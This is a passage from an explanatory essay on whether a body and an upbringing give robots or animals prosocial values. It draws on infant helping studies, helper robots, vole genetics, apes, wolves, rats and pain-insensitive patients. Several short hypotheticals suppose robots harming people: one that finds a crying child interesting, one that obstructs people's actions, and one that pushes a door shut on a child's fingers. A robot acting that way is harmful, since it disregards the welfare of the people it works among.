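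Under the same rule, the robot can fail to help the people who most need it. Suppose it keeps learning from a patient whose grip is so weak that she picks up her cup only half the times she reaches for it. If the robot counts the failed attempts too, $P$ falls to 0.5 and the error can never reach 0.6. The robot has learned to expect her to fail, so it no longer steps in. The researchers avoided this problem by training the system only on completed actions.

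### What infants do

The behaviour that the system imitates is well established. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested whether 24 infants aged 18 months would help a man they had just met when he had trouble, such as reaching in vain for a marker he had dropped or bumping into a closed cabinet with his arms full. In control versions he had no problem to solve, for instance because he had thrown the marker down on purpose. All but two of the infants helped at least once, and they helped more than in the control version in six of the ten tasks. They usually helped before the man looked at them or said anything, and he never rewarded or praised them.

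Younger infants help in fewer ways. Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, gave six of the tasks to 24 infants of that age. Eighteen helped at least once, but as a group they helped reliably only when an object was out of reach. This fits the prediction theory fairly well, since an outstretched arm makes the next step obvious. When an adult dropped a spoon into a box and tried to reach it through a hole that was too small, some infants groped through the hole too and ignored the flap at the side.

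But in three quarters of their helping acts with out-of-reach objects, the infants handed the object straight over, and in the rest they held it for about six seconds before offering it. An infant who was only carrying out the predicted action would have stopped after grasping the object. Baraglia, Nagai and Asada therefore suggest in *State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots* (2015) that the robot should predict the result, such as the ball touching the person's hand, and try to bring that about. They had not yet tested this. Their robot treats hands as ordinary objects, so it might also achieve the result by pulling the hand to the ball.

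Kenward and Gredebäck (2013) provide the main evidence that infants can help without matching another's body to their own, in *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent*. They showed 60 infants aged 17 months a yellow ball with fabric eyes that kept knocking into a barrier. For half the infants, the barrier had gaps that the ball could have gone through. Of the 30 infants who saw the complete barrier, 12 moved the ball past it at least once, compared with 7 of the 30 who saw the gaps.

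That is a small difference, and these infants helped the ball much less often than 18-month-olds help adults. Kenward and Gredebäck conclude that infants don't need a human-like body to copy in order to help, but that mechanisms specific to humans probably matter when infants help people. They also doubt that the infants had simply adopted the ball's goal, because infants who did so should also have copied its knocking, which they rarely did.

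By age two, children seem to respond to what a person needs. In *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need*, 51 two-year-olds tended to fetch the object an adult needed rather than another that would have restored the earlier arrangement just as well. This is evidence against the idea that children only want to put things back in order. It is weaker evidence against the prediction theory, since a good predictor would also expect the adult to pick up the needed object.

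*Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal. Arousal was similar whether the child or somebody else helped, and different when nobody did. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2013), in *A New Look at Children's Prosocial Motivation*, interpret such results as evidence of concern for others' welfare. They may be right, but a prediction error would also disappear no matter who completed the action, so this measurement can't distinguish between the two explanations.

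Cases where finishing an action would help someone who doesn't deserve it are more informative. In *Young children selectively avoid helping people with harmful intentions*, three-year-olds who watched one adult harm another later helped the harmful adult less often than a neutral one. They also helped less if the adult had tried to cause harm and failed, but not if the adult had caused harm by accident. A three-year-old might therefore refuse to help the burglar, while a 14-month-old quite possibly would help. So the robot may be a reasonable model of the earliest helping and still lack whatever makes older children selective.

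### Giving the system a body

For the doctoral dissertation *Prediction Error Minimization for the Emergence of Prosocial Helping Behavior* (2016), Baraglia moved the system to the iCub, a humanoid robot with cameras and arms. This version learned from its own actions. The robot had two objects on a table: a toy car, which rolled when pushed, and a marker, which it could hide under its hand but not move. It tried pushing and covering each object, and remembered only the actions that changed something.

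Five people then began to push or cover the objects but stopped before finishing. In ten trials, the robot finished pushing the car 80% of the time and covered the marker every time, after a delay of about five seconds. It never tried to push the marker or cover the car. The robot's body contributed something in this experiment, because the robot could recognise and complete only actions that had worked for its own hands.

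However, these tasks tested the theory less severely than the earlier ones. The car moves and the marker disappears no matter whose hand does it, so the robot could not make a mistake like keeping the ball. Baraglia also says that helping is a by-product. The robot seems to the other person to be helping, "even though it does not have such an intention".

A further experiment supports the idea that the body improves prediction. Baraglia, Copete and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Experience Alters Action Perception Through Predictive Learning of Sensorimotor Information*, had a simulated iCub reach for objects 500 times before it watched someone else do so. At first, it predicted the other's movements better than a robot that had only watched. Part of its advantage may have come from extra visual practice, since the other's hand started from the same place as its own and followed a similar path.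 The experiment measured what the robot expected and where its attention should go, but not what it wanted.

Imre, Oztop and colleagues (2018), in *Affordance-Based Altruistic Robotic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a more flexible helper robot. It learned from its own experience what it could do with objects, such as grasp them, and used this knowledge to infer a person's goal. It could then reach that goal with different movements from the person's. The design includes a module for the robot's own goals, but they left it inactive in the experiments, so the robot never had to choose between helping and pursuing a goal of its own. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents, by contrast, gave up food they could have eaten.

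People who work with such a robot may not want it to wait for a prediction error before helping. In Baraglia's dissertation, 18 people did tasks with a robot that followed one of three rules for when to help. The robot performed best when it helped whenever it could, even if the prediction error was low. People preferred asking for help to having the robot step in only once they were stuck. The designers set all three rules, and the robot had the same body under each.

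### Curiosity and attachment

Other developmental robots are motivated to explore. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues rewarded a robot dog for learning progress, meaning a fall in its prediction errors, and put it on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite or swat. It moved on from things it had mastered and things it could not learn, and so worked through a series of activities in an order that nobody had set. In this approach, according to *Physical AI*, the skills a robot acquires become stepping stones to more complex ones.

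The order of the activities depended on the robot's body, since a robot without a mouth would never have discovered biting, but the designers built in its drive to learn. Curiosity is certainly human-like, but like hunger, it doesn't involve concern for others' welfare. A curious robot might spend an afternoon with a child because children are hard to predict, then leave once it could predict what the child would do. It might also find it interesting if the child cried whenever it took a toy away.

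Lola Cañamero and colleagues have built robots with something closer to attachment. In one design, unfamiliar things raise a robot's arousal, and a caregiver's touch or attention lowers it. The robot looks for its caregiver when it meets too much novelty, and goes back to exploring once it is calm. It can adjust to how responsive a particular person is, as infants seem to. A related model by Ogino and colleagues, which Asada discusses, gives a robot a need for relatedness that grows as it shares emotions with a caregiver.

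These robots have a reason to want people near them, whereas the household robot that needed to keep its battery charged had one only if people controlled the plug. But a robot can want comfort from a person without caring whether that person is comfortable. If it needed soothing, it could wake its owner at three in the morning and be content once soothed, even though the owner had lost sleep. A caregiver's responsiveness can change how often the robot seeks contact, but its designers decided beforehand that contact would feel like relief.

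Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026), in *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, try to make a simulated infant's experience more realistic. They observe that simulators commonly model infants alone, so they added a caregiver who holds and soothes the infant. They recorded what the infant sees and whether each touch comes from its own body, the caregiver or the surroundings. The simulator replays recorded encounters, so the caregiver can't respond to anything new the infant does. The video that upset Murray and Trevarthen's babies had the same limitation. The simulator could supply good training data for an experiment on motives, but Vaculinova and Hoffmann measured touch and vision.

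### What came from the body and what came from the designers

The iCub learned through its body which actions have effects, and used this to infer what a person was trying to do. Its designers supplied the rule that it should complete an action when somebody stalled. With the same body, training and predictions, they could have made it prevent the predicted action instead, for example by holding the car still when a person reached to push it. It would have predicted people's actions just as well, and its experience with its own hands would have made it better at obstructing them.

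The rule the designers chose is still surprisingly simple. Unlike the coupled drive, it contains no term for another person's welfare, yet it produces behaviour that looks like kindness from the recipient's point of view. This gives some support to shard theory, which assumes that built-in rewards are simple. An infant might begin with a general urge to see actions completed and come to care about the people it helps because helping them is pleasant.

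None of these robots came to care about people, and the experiments did not test for it. A test would need a situation in which completing an action and doing a person good require different behavior, to show which one the robot continues to pursue. Suppose someone is closing a heavy door and it stops because a child's fingers are in the hinge. A robot that had come to care about people would open the door, while one that acted only to make its predictions come true would push it shut.

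## Animals: similar bodies with different values, and the reverse

Engineers could have given the iCub a rule for obstructing people instead of helping them, without changing its body. A similar comparison is possible among animals. Some related species have much the same body but very different social motives, and some animals were raised in a family of another species. Scientists call such a comparison a natural experiment when circumstances outside their control have changed one factor and left others roughly unchanged.

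Comparisons between species are less controlled than simulations, because any two species differ in more than one way. Their advantage is that the animals really do go hungry, get hurt and die. Researchers have to infer an animal's values from its behavior, usually in one or two test situations, and that is rarely enough to show that the animal pursues something for its own sake.

### Two voles and one receptor

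Prairie voles and meadow voles are small North American rodents that look much alike. A male and female prairie vole form a lasting pair, huddle and raise their pups together, which happens in fewer than 5% of mammal species. Meadow voles live mostly alone and mate with several partners. Prairie voles also have far more receptors for the chemical messenger vasopressin in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward system.

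Lim, Wang and colleagues (2004), in *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species*, used a virus to carry the prairie vole's receptor gene into this region in adult male meadow voles, which raised receptor levels there to about three times those of control animals. Each male lived with a sexually receptive female for a day, then spent three hours in a set of connected chambers, with that female tethered in one and an unfamiliar female in another. All 11 males with the extra receptors huddled more with their partner than with the stranger, compared with 12 of 20 control males, which is about what chance would produce. The treated males did not spend significantly more time with strangers than the controls did, so they had become more attached to one female and not just more sociable.

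These males had grown up as meadow voles, and they had the same limbs, senses and appetites as the controls. Lim and colleagues suggest that the receptor helps the brain link the pleasure of mating to the smell of a particular female. Although the receptor is part of the body, changing it is more like editing a robot's reward function than giving the robot a new arm, because it changes which experiences the animal finds worth repeating.

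The treated males did not become like prairie voles in other ways. They approached pups sooner and stayed nearer to them, but were no quicker to retrieve them and spent no more time licking them or huddling with them. The researchers also point out that the gene worked only because meadow voles already had circuits for it to act on.

Later work on a related messenger, oxytocin, gives reason to doubt that any single receptor controls attachment. Drug experiments had suggested for decades that prairie voles can't form pairs unless their oxytocin receptors work. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to breed three lines of prairie voles without a working receptor. After a week with a mate, these voles still preferred their partner to a stranger. They also cared for their pups, although fewer of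 the mothers' pups survived to weaning.

The drugs may also have affected other receptors, or voles that never had the receptor may have developed another route to the same behaviour. Larry Young, a co-author of the 2004 experiment, said in Science News' *Prairie voles can find partners just fine without the ‘love hormone’ oxytocin* that his group had replicated the result. He suggested that the circuit might come to depend on oxytocin only if exposed to it.

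The oxytocin receptor still affects how attachments form. In *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025) report that ordinary females preferred their partner after six hours together, and ordinary males after five days. Voles without the receptor showed no preference after the same time, but developed one when they stayed together longer. Even after bonding, females without the receptor were friendlier to unfamiliar males than ordinary females were. A study of friendships between voles of the same sex found something similar. Its senior researcher, Annaliese Beery, concluded in Neuroscience News' *Friendship Chemistry* that oxytocin affects whom voles are social with more than how social they are.

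Engineers who wanted to copy an animal's social drives into a machine, as Byrnes proposes, would therefore need to copy several overlapping mechanisms, and one copied alone might have a quite different effect in the machine. *Individual Differences in Social Behavior and Cortical Vasopressin Receptor* notes that the vasopressin mechanism in voles does not seem to be general. *The deletion of the arginine vasopressin 1a receptor* (2025) reports that hamsters without the same receptor are more aggressive than other hamsters.

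### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are so alike that zoologists did not recognise bonobos as a separate kind of ape until about 1930. The two are equally close relatives of humans. Male chimpanzees sometimes coerce females into mating, and they kill other chimpanzees, whereas nobody has confirmed a case of one bonobo killing another. This contrast gave bonobos a reputation for gentleness, but recent observations only partly support it.

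*Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compared three bonobo communities in the Democratic Republic of Congo with two chimpanzee communities in Tanzania. Observers followed 12 male bonobos for 2,047 hours and 14 male chimpanzees for 7,309 hours. The bonobos were involved in aggressive acts 2.8 times as often as the chimpanzees, and in acts involving physical contact 3 times as often. In both species, males that made more physical attacks also mated more.

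Male chimpanzees and male bonobos differed in whom they attacked and how often they joined forces. Male chimpanzees attacked females in 211 of 654 recorded incidents, while male bonobos did so in only 16 of 521. Male chimpanzees joined forces in about 13% of their attacks, compared with 1% for male bonobos.

These alliances might explain why chimpanzees fight less often. Mouginot and colleagues refer to a standard model from evolutionary game theory, Hawk-Dove, in which two animals meet over a prize worth $V$ and losing a serious fight costs $C$. When $C$ is larger than $V$, a population settles down with animals fighting in a fraction

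$$\frac{V}{C}$$

of encounters and backing off in the rest. Suppose the prize is worth 2. If losing costs 4, animals are willing to fight half the time. If the opponent might return with friends and the cost rises to 10, they are willing to fight a fifth of the time. An animal can therefore be more peaceful from day to day because fights are more dangerous, even if it wants the prize just as much. Behaviour can differ between species for reasons that have little to do with values.

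Captivity removes some of these differences in circumstances. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) studied 189 apes in 22 zoo groups and found no difference between the species in overall aggression, though groups of the same species varied a great deal. But female bonobos attacked males more than males attacked females, while chimpanzees showed the opposite pattern. Zoos feed and house both species, so their present surroundings probably don't explain all of that difference.

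Living conditions may account for some of the differences in values between animals with similar bodies. In the wild, female chimpanzees are less sociable than males, partly because they compete for food. *Female Affiliation and Status in Semi‐Free‐Ranging Chimpanzees* describes 45 chimpanzees in a sanctuary where keepers provide food. The females were as friendly as the males, often attacked in coalitions, and were equally likely to attack either sex. A few outranked the lowest-ranking males.

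Wild female bonobos rely on coalitions too. In one long study, they won 1,099 of 1,786 conflicts with males, although males are larger, according to Scimex's *Bonobos may be forming girl gangs to get power over males*. Females directed 85% of their coalitions at males. *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos* (Pashchevskaya, Fruth and colleagues, 2025) describes several females violently assaulting an adult male while most of the group was present. Some of his close maternal relatives were there but did not help him.

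The largest remaining difference between the apes is how they treat other groups. *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (Samuni and Surbeck, 2023) describes bonobos that groomed, formed alliances and shared food with members of other groups. Chimpanzees share food only within their own group. Brian Hare, an anthropologist who helped develop the theory that bonobos evolved to be less aggressive, told The New York Times (2024) that chimpanzees murder and bonobos don't, though he also said the theory needed refinement.

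Similar bodies and long familiarity don't reliably prevent chimpanzees from killing each other. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the violence that followed when the very large Ngogo group in Uganda split in two. At least seven adults and 17 infants died, according to 404 Media's *World’s Largest Group of Chimps Waging Deadly ‘Civil War,’ Scientists Discover*. The chimpanzees had shared the same forest, and some had been on friendly terms for decades.

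### Chimpanzees and unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. People often turn down a low offer, giving up money to deny the proposer a larger share. In 2007 Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello adapted the game for 11 chimpanzees. The proposer chose between two trays that divided ten raisins differently, for example eight and two or five and five, and pulled the chosen tray halfway. The responder could accept by pulling it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or reject the offer by leaving the tray alone for a minute.

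The chimpanzee responders accepted almost every offer that gave them at least one raisin, even when the proposer could have chosen an equal split. Jensen and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees care about what they get and not about fairness. If so, long childhoods, scarce food and constant dealings with partners have not given our closest relatives the concern for fairness that many people have.

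Critics argued that the chimpanzees accepted unfair offers because of the procedure. A person can reject an offer immediately, but the chimpanzees had to wait beside the food for a minute to reject one. Patricia Smith and Alan Silberberg ran the same procedure with people, using money instead of food. People still rejected unfair offers when they had to wait one minute, but accepted them, as the chimpanzees had, when they had to wait five. The chimpanzees waited only one minute, but that may seem much longer to a chimpanzee with raisins in front of it.

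In 2013 Darby Proctor and colleagues had chimpanzees choose between tokens that stood for an equal and an unequal division of food. The chimpanzees chose the equal division more often when their partner had to agree. Jensen and colleagues replied that no partner ever refused, so the proposers risked nothing by being selfish. The dispute does not change the main finding about responders, because no version of the game has shown chimpanzees regularly giving up food to punish an unfair division.

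Chimpanzees will punish a thief, however. In another experiment by the same team, they often collapsed a table of food when another chimpanzee had taken the food from them, but did so less often when an experimenter had moved it to the other chimpanzee. They seem to have something like a desire for revenge without much that resembles a sense of fairness. In some small human societies, such as the Machiguenga of Peru, responders hardly ever reject low offers, so a machine that accepted an unfair share would still be within the human range.

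### Dogs and wolves

Dogs are Cruz's best example of animals that fit into human social life. They descend from wolves and can still interbreed with them, so raising a wolf puppy in a human home comes close to testing whether dogs are friendly because of their upbringing or their ancestry.

In 2021 Hannah Salomons and colleagues compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies, aged 5 to 18 weeks. The wolves had much more human company, since people fed them by hand and slept beside them from about ten days after birth, while the dogs stayed with their mothers and litters. Yet the dogs were about 30 times as likely to approach a stranger. They were also better at finding hidden food by following a pointing finger. The two groups did about equally well in tests of memory and self-control, so the wolves weren't simply slower to develop.

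Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues objected that the puppies differed in upbringing as well as species. The wolves had more human contact, but being taken from their mothers at ten days might have made them warier. Hansen Wheat and colleagues also argued that a puppy that won't go near a stranger will do badly at following the stranger's gestures, whether or not it understands them. Salomons and colleagues replied with further analyses that they thought supported their original conclusion.

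The second objection weakens claims about what dogs understand more than claims about what they want, because readiness to approach people is itself the motive in question. The difference in upbringing matters for both kinds of claim. Other researchers have raised wolves and dogs the same way and still found some differences. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* reports that eight-week-old wolves struggled in their handlers' arms and bit them more often than dogs of the same age.

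Hand-raised wolves can still become attached to people. Hansen Wheat and colleagues raised ten wolves and twelve dogs alike and tested them at 23 weeks, using a procedure that psychologists developed for infants. A familiar person and a stranger took turns entering and leaving a room. Much like the dogs, the wolves sought contact with the familiar person and greeted that person more warmly than the stranger. They were also more uneasy than the dogs around the stranger, and the familiar person's presence seemed to calm them.

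Dogs may not owe their capacity for attachment to domestication. *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation* defends the Canine Cooperation Hypothesis, which holds that wolves were already attentive, tolerant and cooperative with one another, and that dogs extended these tendencies to people. On this view, domestication mainly made dogs less afraid of people and easier to socialise. *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* also describes both species as cooperating with people.

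An experiment with foxes gives clearer evidence that heredity can produce friendliness to people. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farm foxes in Siberia, choosing as parents the foxes in each generation that reacted most calmly to humans. The foxes had little human contact, so they couldn't have learned tameness from affectionate owners. Within about six generations, some pups whined for attention and licked the experimenters. When researchers had aggressive mothers rear pups from the tame line, the pups still grew up tame.

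The foxes became friendly because people kept breeding the friendly ones, and robots would not undergo that selection just by living with people. The hand-raised wolves suggest that human company can still greatly influence an animal that already forms attachments. A robot like those wolves might be devoted to the family that raised it but wary of every visitor.

### Chimpanzees in human homes

Some families have gone further and raised a chimpanzee like a child. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months alongside their slightly older son, Donald. She wore clothes, ate with a spoon and learned to respond to dozens of phrases. She kissed people to make up after misbehaving. She never learned to speak, and Donald began to imitate her food calls.

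Viki, a chimpanzee, lived with Keith and Catherine Hayes from soon after her birth in 1947. After years of training she could say about four words, including "mama" and "cup". When the Hayeses asked her to sort photographs of people and animals, she put her own picture with the people and her chimpanzee father's with the animals. She may have felt she belonged with people, or she may only have been grouping the faces and clothes she was used to seeing.

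The most suggestive evidence about values comes from Lucy, a chimpanzee who lived with Maurice and Jane Temerlin in Oklahoma from the age of a few days. Maurice Temerlin wrote that when Jane was upset, Lucy put an arm round her and kissed her. As Lucy matured, she showed sexual interest in men and was afraid of the first chimpanzee she met. The Temerlins found her too strong and destructive to keep and sent her to the Gambia, where it took years to get her used to living like a chimpanzee.

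These are single cases, and the people who recorded them loved the animals or had a theory to test. The cases also include no comparison with chimpanzees raised by other chimpanzees, which comfort one another too. Lucy may have had an ordinary chimpanzee's impulse to comfort and directed it at her human family.

A controlled experiment with farm animals supports that reading, at least for sexual preference. Keith Kendrick and colleagues gave newborn lambs to goats and newborn kids to sheep, while letting them mix with both species. As adults, the males strongly preferred females of their foster mother's species, and still did three years later. Their upbringing determined which species they courted, but they had not learned the desire to mate from their foster mothers.

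### Whom a rat will free

Rats provide a larger body of evidence on how company affects the motive to help. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) put a free rat in an arena with another rat shut inside a plastic tube, whose door opened only from the outside. Each free rat had an hour a day for 12 days. If it had not opened the door after 40 minutes, the researchers opened it halfway. The free rats were all albinos, and the trapped rats were either albinos or hooded rats, a strain with black and white fur.

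| Free albino rat's experience | Trapped rat | Learned to open the door |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with an albino | Its albino cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with an albino | Albino strangers | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with a hooded rat | Its hooded cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| No contact with hooded rats | Hooded strangers | 4 of 16 |
| Had lived with one hooded rat for two weeks | Hooded strangers | 8 of 12 |
| Grew up in a hooded family from birth | Hooded strangers | 5 of 8 |
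| Grew up in a hooded family from birth | Albino strangers | 1 of 8 |

Living with one hooded rat for two weeks was enough to make most albino rats help other hooded rats, even after a week back with an albino companion. The daily sessions in the arena also brought albino and hooded rats together, but did not have this effect. Perhaps the rats needed to live together and not just meet, or perhaps the sessions were too short and too stressful.

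The fostered rats are the most direct evidence about embodiment. They had lived all their lives in the same kind of body as the trapped albinos, but only one of the eight learned to free them. A similar body can help one agent read another's condition, as it did for Yoshida and Man's self-decoder, but it did not make these rats want to help.

The researchers report a probability of 0.04 that chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between five of eight and one of eight, but an exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives about 0.12. The one fostered rat that freed albinos was also the only one that had been with albino pups after his eyes opened, which supports the researchers' interpretation. The pattern also holds across the whole experiment, in which 34 of the 47 rats tested with a familiar strain became helpers, compared with 5 of 24 tested with an unfamiliar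 one.

Fostered rats were also more anxious than the others, and those that opened the door began around day 8 instead of day 4 or 5. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues did not foster any albinos in other albino families, so they can't say whether the anxiety came from fostering itself or from growing up with another strain. Anxiety alone would not explain why fostered rats helped hooded strangers more than albino ones.

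A rat might open the door because it wants company. The freed rat stayed in the arena for the rest of the hour, so the helper always gained a companion. Rats that became helpers also fought less with the freed rat than the others did, as one would expect if rats free those they like to be with. In an earlier experiment, rats kept opening the door when the freed rat came out into a separate space. But Silberberg and colleagues pointed out that these rats had first learned to open the door when doing so brought them company, and reported that rats without that history were slow to free a companion they could not join.

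Later results suggest that wanting company doesn't fully explain why rats help each other. Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel found that rats learned to release a cagemate from a pool of water even when the two stayed apart afterwards. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave rats a drug that reduces anxiety, and these rats still opened a tube to get chocolate but mostly stopped freeing other rats. Rats seem to help partly because another rat's distress upsets them.

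Relieving one's own upset differs from wanting the other to be well, but it works much like the coupled drive in the simulations. In rats, though, the reaction to distress is probably inherited, and living with others seems to determine whose distress triggers it. A shard theorist could instead explain the results by supposing that two weeks of warmth and play made anything that looked and smelled like a hooded rat attractive. The fostering experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

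### Helping in very different bodies

Some animals with bodies quite unlike ours behave in familiar ways. Dolphins hold an injured companion near the surface so that it can breathe. Orlaith Fraser and Thomas Bugnyar watched 13 young ravens for two years and found that after a serious fight, bystanders often sat close to the victim or preened it. Bystanders were more likely to do this for victims with whom they already had a close relationship.

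Ants also help each other. In 2009 Elise Nowbahari and colleagues tied ants down with nylon thread and partly buried them in sand. Nestmates dug the sand away and bit at the thread. They did not help ants from other colonies, or nestmates that were anaesthetised and so could not signal. African Matabele ants carry home nestmates that termites have injured and tend their wounds. In one experiment, about 80% of injured ants died when they were alone, compared with about 10% when nestmates could treat them.

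An ant might do all this by following a few chemical signals, without anything like concern. Baraglia's helping system similarly completed people's actions without any aim of doing them good. Still, animals with wings, flippers or six legs behave in ways that people would count as care for friends or relatives. Ravens, dolphins and ants all depend on companions or a colony over a long time, so natural selection could favour a tendency to keep those companions alive.

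An octopus is close to the machine that Man and Damasio imagine: it is soft, its arms are full of sensors, and a predator can easily injure it. It also learns well. But most octopuses live alone, and many will eat a smaller octopus. A female guards her eggs, usually until she dies, and her young grow up without parents. This suggests that vulnerability alone does not lead a clever animal to care about others.

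Christov-Moore and colleagues could fairly reply that they expect care only among agents that depend on one another. Some octopuses off eastern Australia also live more socially. They gather where shelter is good, though they sometimes throw silt at their neighbours. In 2018 Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen gave a few octopuses MDMA, a drug that makes people more sociable, and the animals spent more time near another octopus. Like the meadow voles, octopuses may have circuits that could support social behaviour but seldom do in ordinary life.

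### Body, ancestry, surroundings and upbringing

The body seems to explain most about how animals help each other. A dolphin lifts its companion to the surface because dolphins can drown, and an ant helps by biting a thread because it has jaws and no hands. The body also determines what an animal can lack, and so what another animal could give it. It explains much less about whether the other animal is inclined to help, since voles with similar bodies differ in this inclination, while ravens and dolphins overlap despite their very different bodies.

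Inherited reactions explain that inclination better. The strongest evidence comes from the voles and foxes, whose behaviour changed when researchers changed their heredity. An animal's way of life affects the inclination partly by favouring some inherited reactions over many generations. It can also act within a lifetime, as when a reliable food supply makes female chimpanzees more sociable. Neither effect guarantees kindness, since male chimpanzees' dependence on allies makes them both loyal to one another and dangerous to neighbouring groups.

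Upbringing often determines whom an animal directs its existing motives towards. It led the rats to help unfamiliar hooded rats, the rams to court goats and, perhaps, Lucy to comfort Jane Temerlin. This effect is large, and it could be the most important one for people who might live with a robot, since they would want to be among those it helps. But upbringing can only direct a motive that is already there, and wolves, rats and chimpanzees all have one.

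No animal can show what upbringing would do without that motive. Selection has shaped every species in these comparisons over a long history, and an animal born with no inherited likes or fears would probably not eat or make friends. The evidence also can't isolate the effect of the body, because bodies and inherited reactions evolved together. A fairer test of the body would look at people who lack a limb, a sense or the ability to move, because they still have human ancestry and a human family.

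## People whose bodily experience is unusual

In 1749 the French philosopher Denis Diderot wrote that he suspected blind people were less humane than others. Most signs of suffering are visible, and he asked how a blind man could tell someone urinating from someone bleeding in silence. His suspicion is an early version of a claim researchers can now test. If people share values because they share bodily experiences, those who have always lacked an important experience should care about different things.

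### Never having felt pain

Congenital insensitivity to pain is a rare genetic condition in which people are born unable to feel pain. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared about a dozen patients with this condition to people who feel pain normally. Participants read or heard descriptions of painful situations and rated how much each would hurt. They also judged from faces whether someone was in pain, and watched clips of painful accidents in which nobody grimaced or cried out.

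The patients rated the described situations much as other people did, and were about as likely to see pain in a face. But they gave the clips lower and more variable ratings and reacted to them less emotionally. Among the patients, but not the comparison group, those who scored higher on a measure of emotional empathy also gave higher pain ratings. Empathy could therefore make up for much of the missing experience, but a patient with little of it could badly underestimate an injury if the victim kept quiet.

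Danziger's team then scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 other people as they looked at injuries and pained faces. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that two regions linked to pain, the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, responded in both groups. Danziger had expected a huge difference between the groups, according to Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*. The groups did differ in regions near the brain's midline that people use when they take another's perspective. More empathic patients had more activity there, but the other participants showed no such link. Danziger said that empathy in these patients is "far from automatic".

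The similarity between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks. With 13 people in each, a study has a good chance of detecting only differences larger than one standard deviation, which is very large for psychology. It is also unclear what activity in those two regions means. In 2016 Tim Salomons and colleagues pricked two people who can't feel pain and four who can, and saw the same pattern of brain activity in both groups. According to HCPLive's *questioning the pain matrix*, Salomons concluded that the pattern is a response to anything that grabs attention. The neuroscientist Tor Wager objected in Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* that the study had not isolated the part of the activity that rises with pain. If Salomons is right, normal activity in Danziger's patients doesn't show that they shared the victim's feeling. The ratings are better evidence, and they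 show a limited deficit.

These patients seem to have developed empathy without feeling pain themselves, which poses a problem for Asada's proposal that a robot could develop empathy by first feeling pain. But they had felt grief and rejection, and Jarrett suggests they may have drawn on those feelings. A robot that had never been in any unpleasant state would have nothing similar to draw on.

Danziger's tasks also measured how well patients recognised other people's pain and how much it upset them, but not whether they would give anything up to stop it. Someone who underestimates how much a burn hurts may be slow to help and still care a great deal about people who are burned. Similarly, Yoshida and Man's coupled agents kept feeding a partner whose hunger they misread.

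### Dulling one's own pain

Experiments on people who can feel pain suggest a closer connection between their own pain and their empathy. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) gave 49 volunteers a placebo pill and convinced them it was a powerful painkiller. Another 53 volunteers had no such treatment. All of them received electric shocks and watched another person receive them. They rated their own pain, the other person's pain and how unpleasant it was to watch. The placebo group gave lower ratings on all three, even though the researchers had told them the pill didn't change the other person's pain.

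In a second experiment, 50 new volunteers took the fake painkiller, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids. Naltrexone cancelled the fake painkiller's effects on people's own pain and on their empathy, which suggests that the same chemistry is involved in both.

Later work from the same Vienna laboratory has produced less clear results. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) registered their predictions in advance and tested 90 people in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*. The fake painkiller again reduced people's own pain, but this time it barely changed their ratings of somebody else's. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 people naltrexone without a fake painkiller, telling them it would improve their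 brain scans. The researchers expected the drug to increase both pain and empathy, but it slightly reduced both.

The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations. A minus sign means lower ratings with the treatment than without it.

| Experiment | People | Treatment | Own pain | Other's pain | Unpleasantness of watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, first | 102 | Fake painkiller | −0.79 | −0.52 | −0.44 |
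| 2015, second | 50 | Naltrexone added to fake painkiller | +0.62 | +0.70 | +0.63 |
| 2022 | 90 | Fake painkiller | Lower | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| 2026 | 35 | Naltrexone alone | −0.43 | −0.21 (not reliable) | −0.36 |

An effect of 0.52 means about 70% of the untreated group rated the other person's pain above the treated group's average. With no effect, it would be 50%. In 2022 the effects on empathy were between 0.04 and 0.15. The 2026 figures compare the same people on two occasions, so they aren't on quite the same scale as the others.

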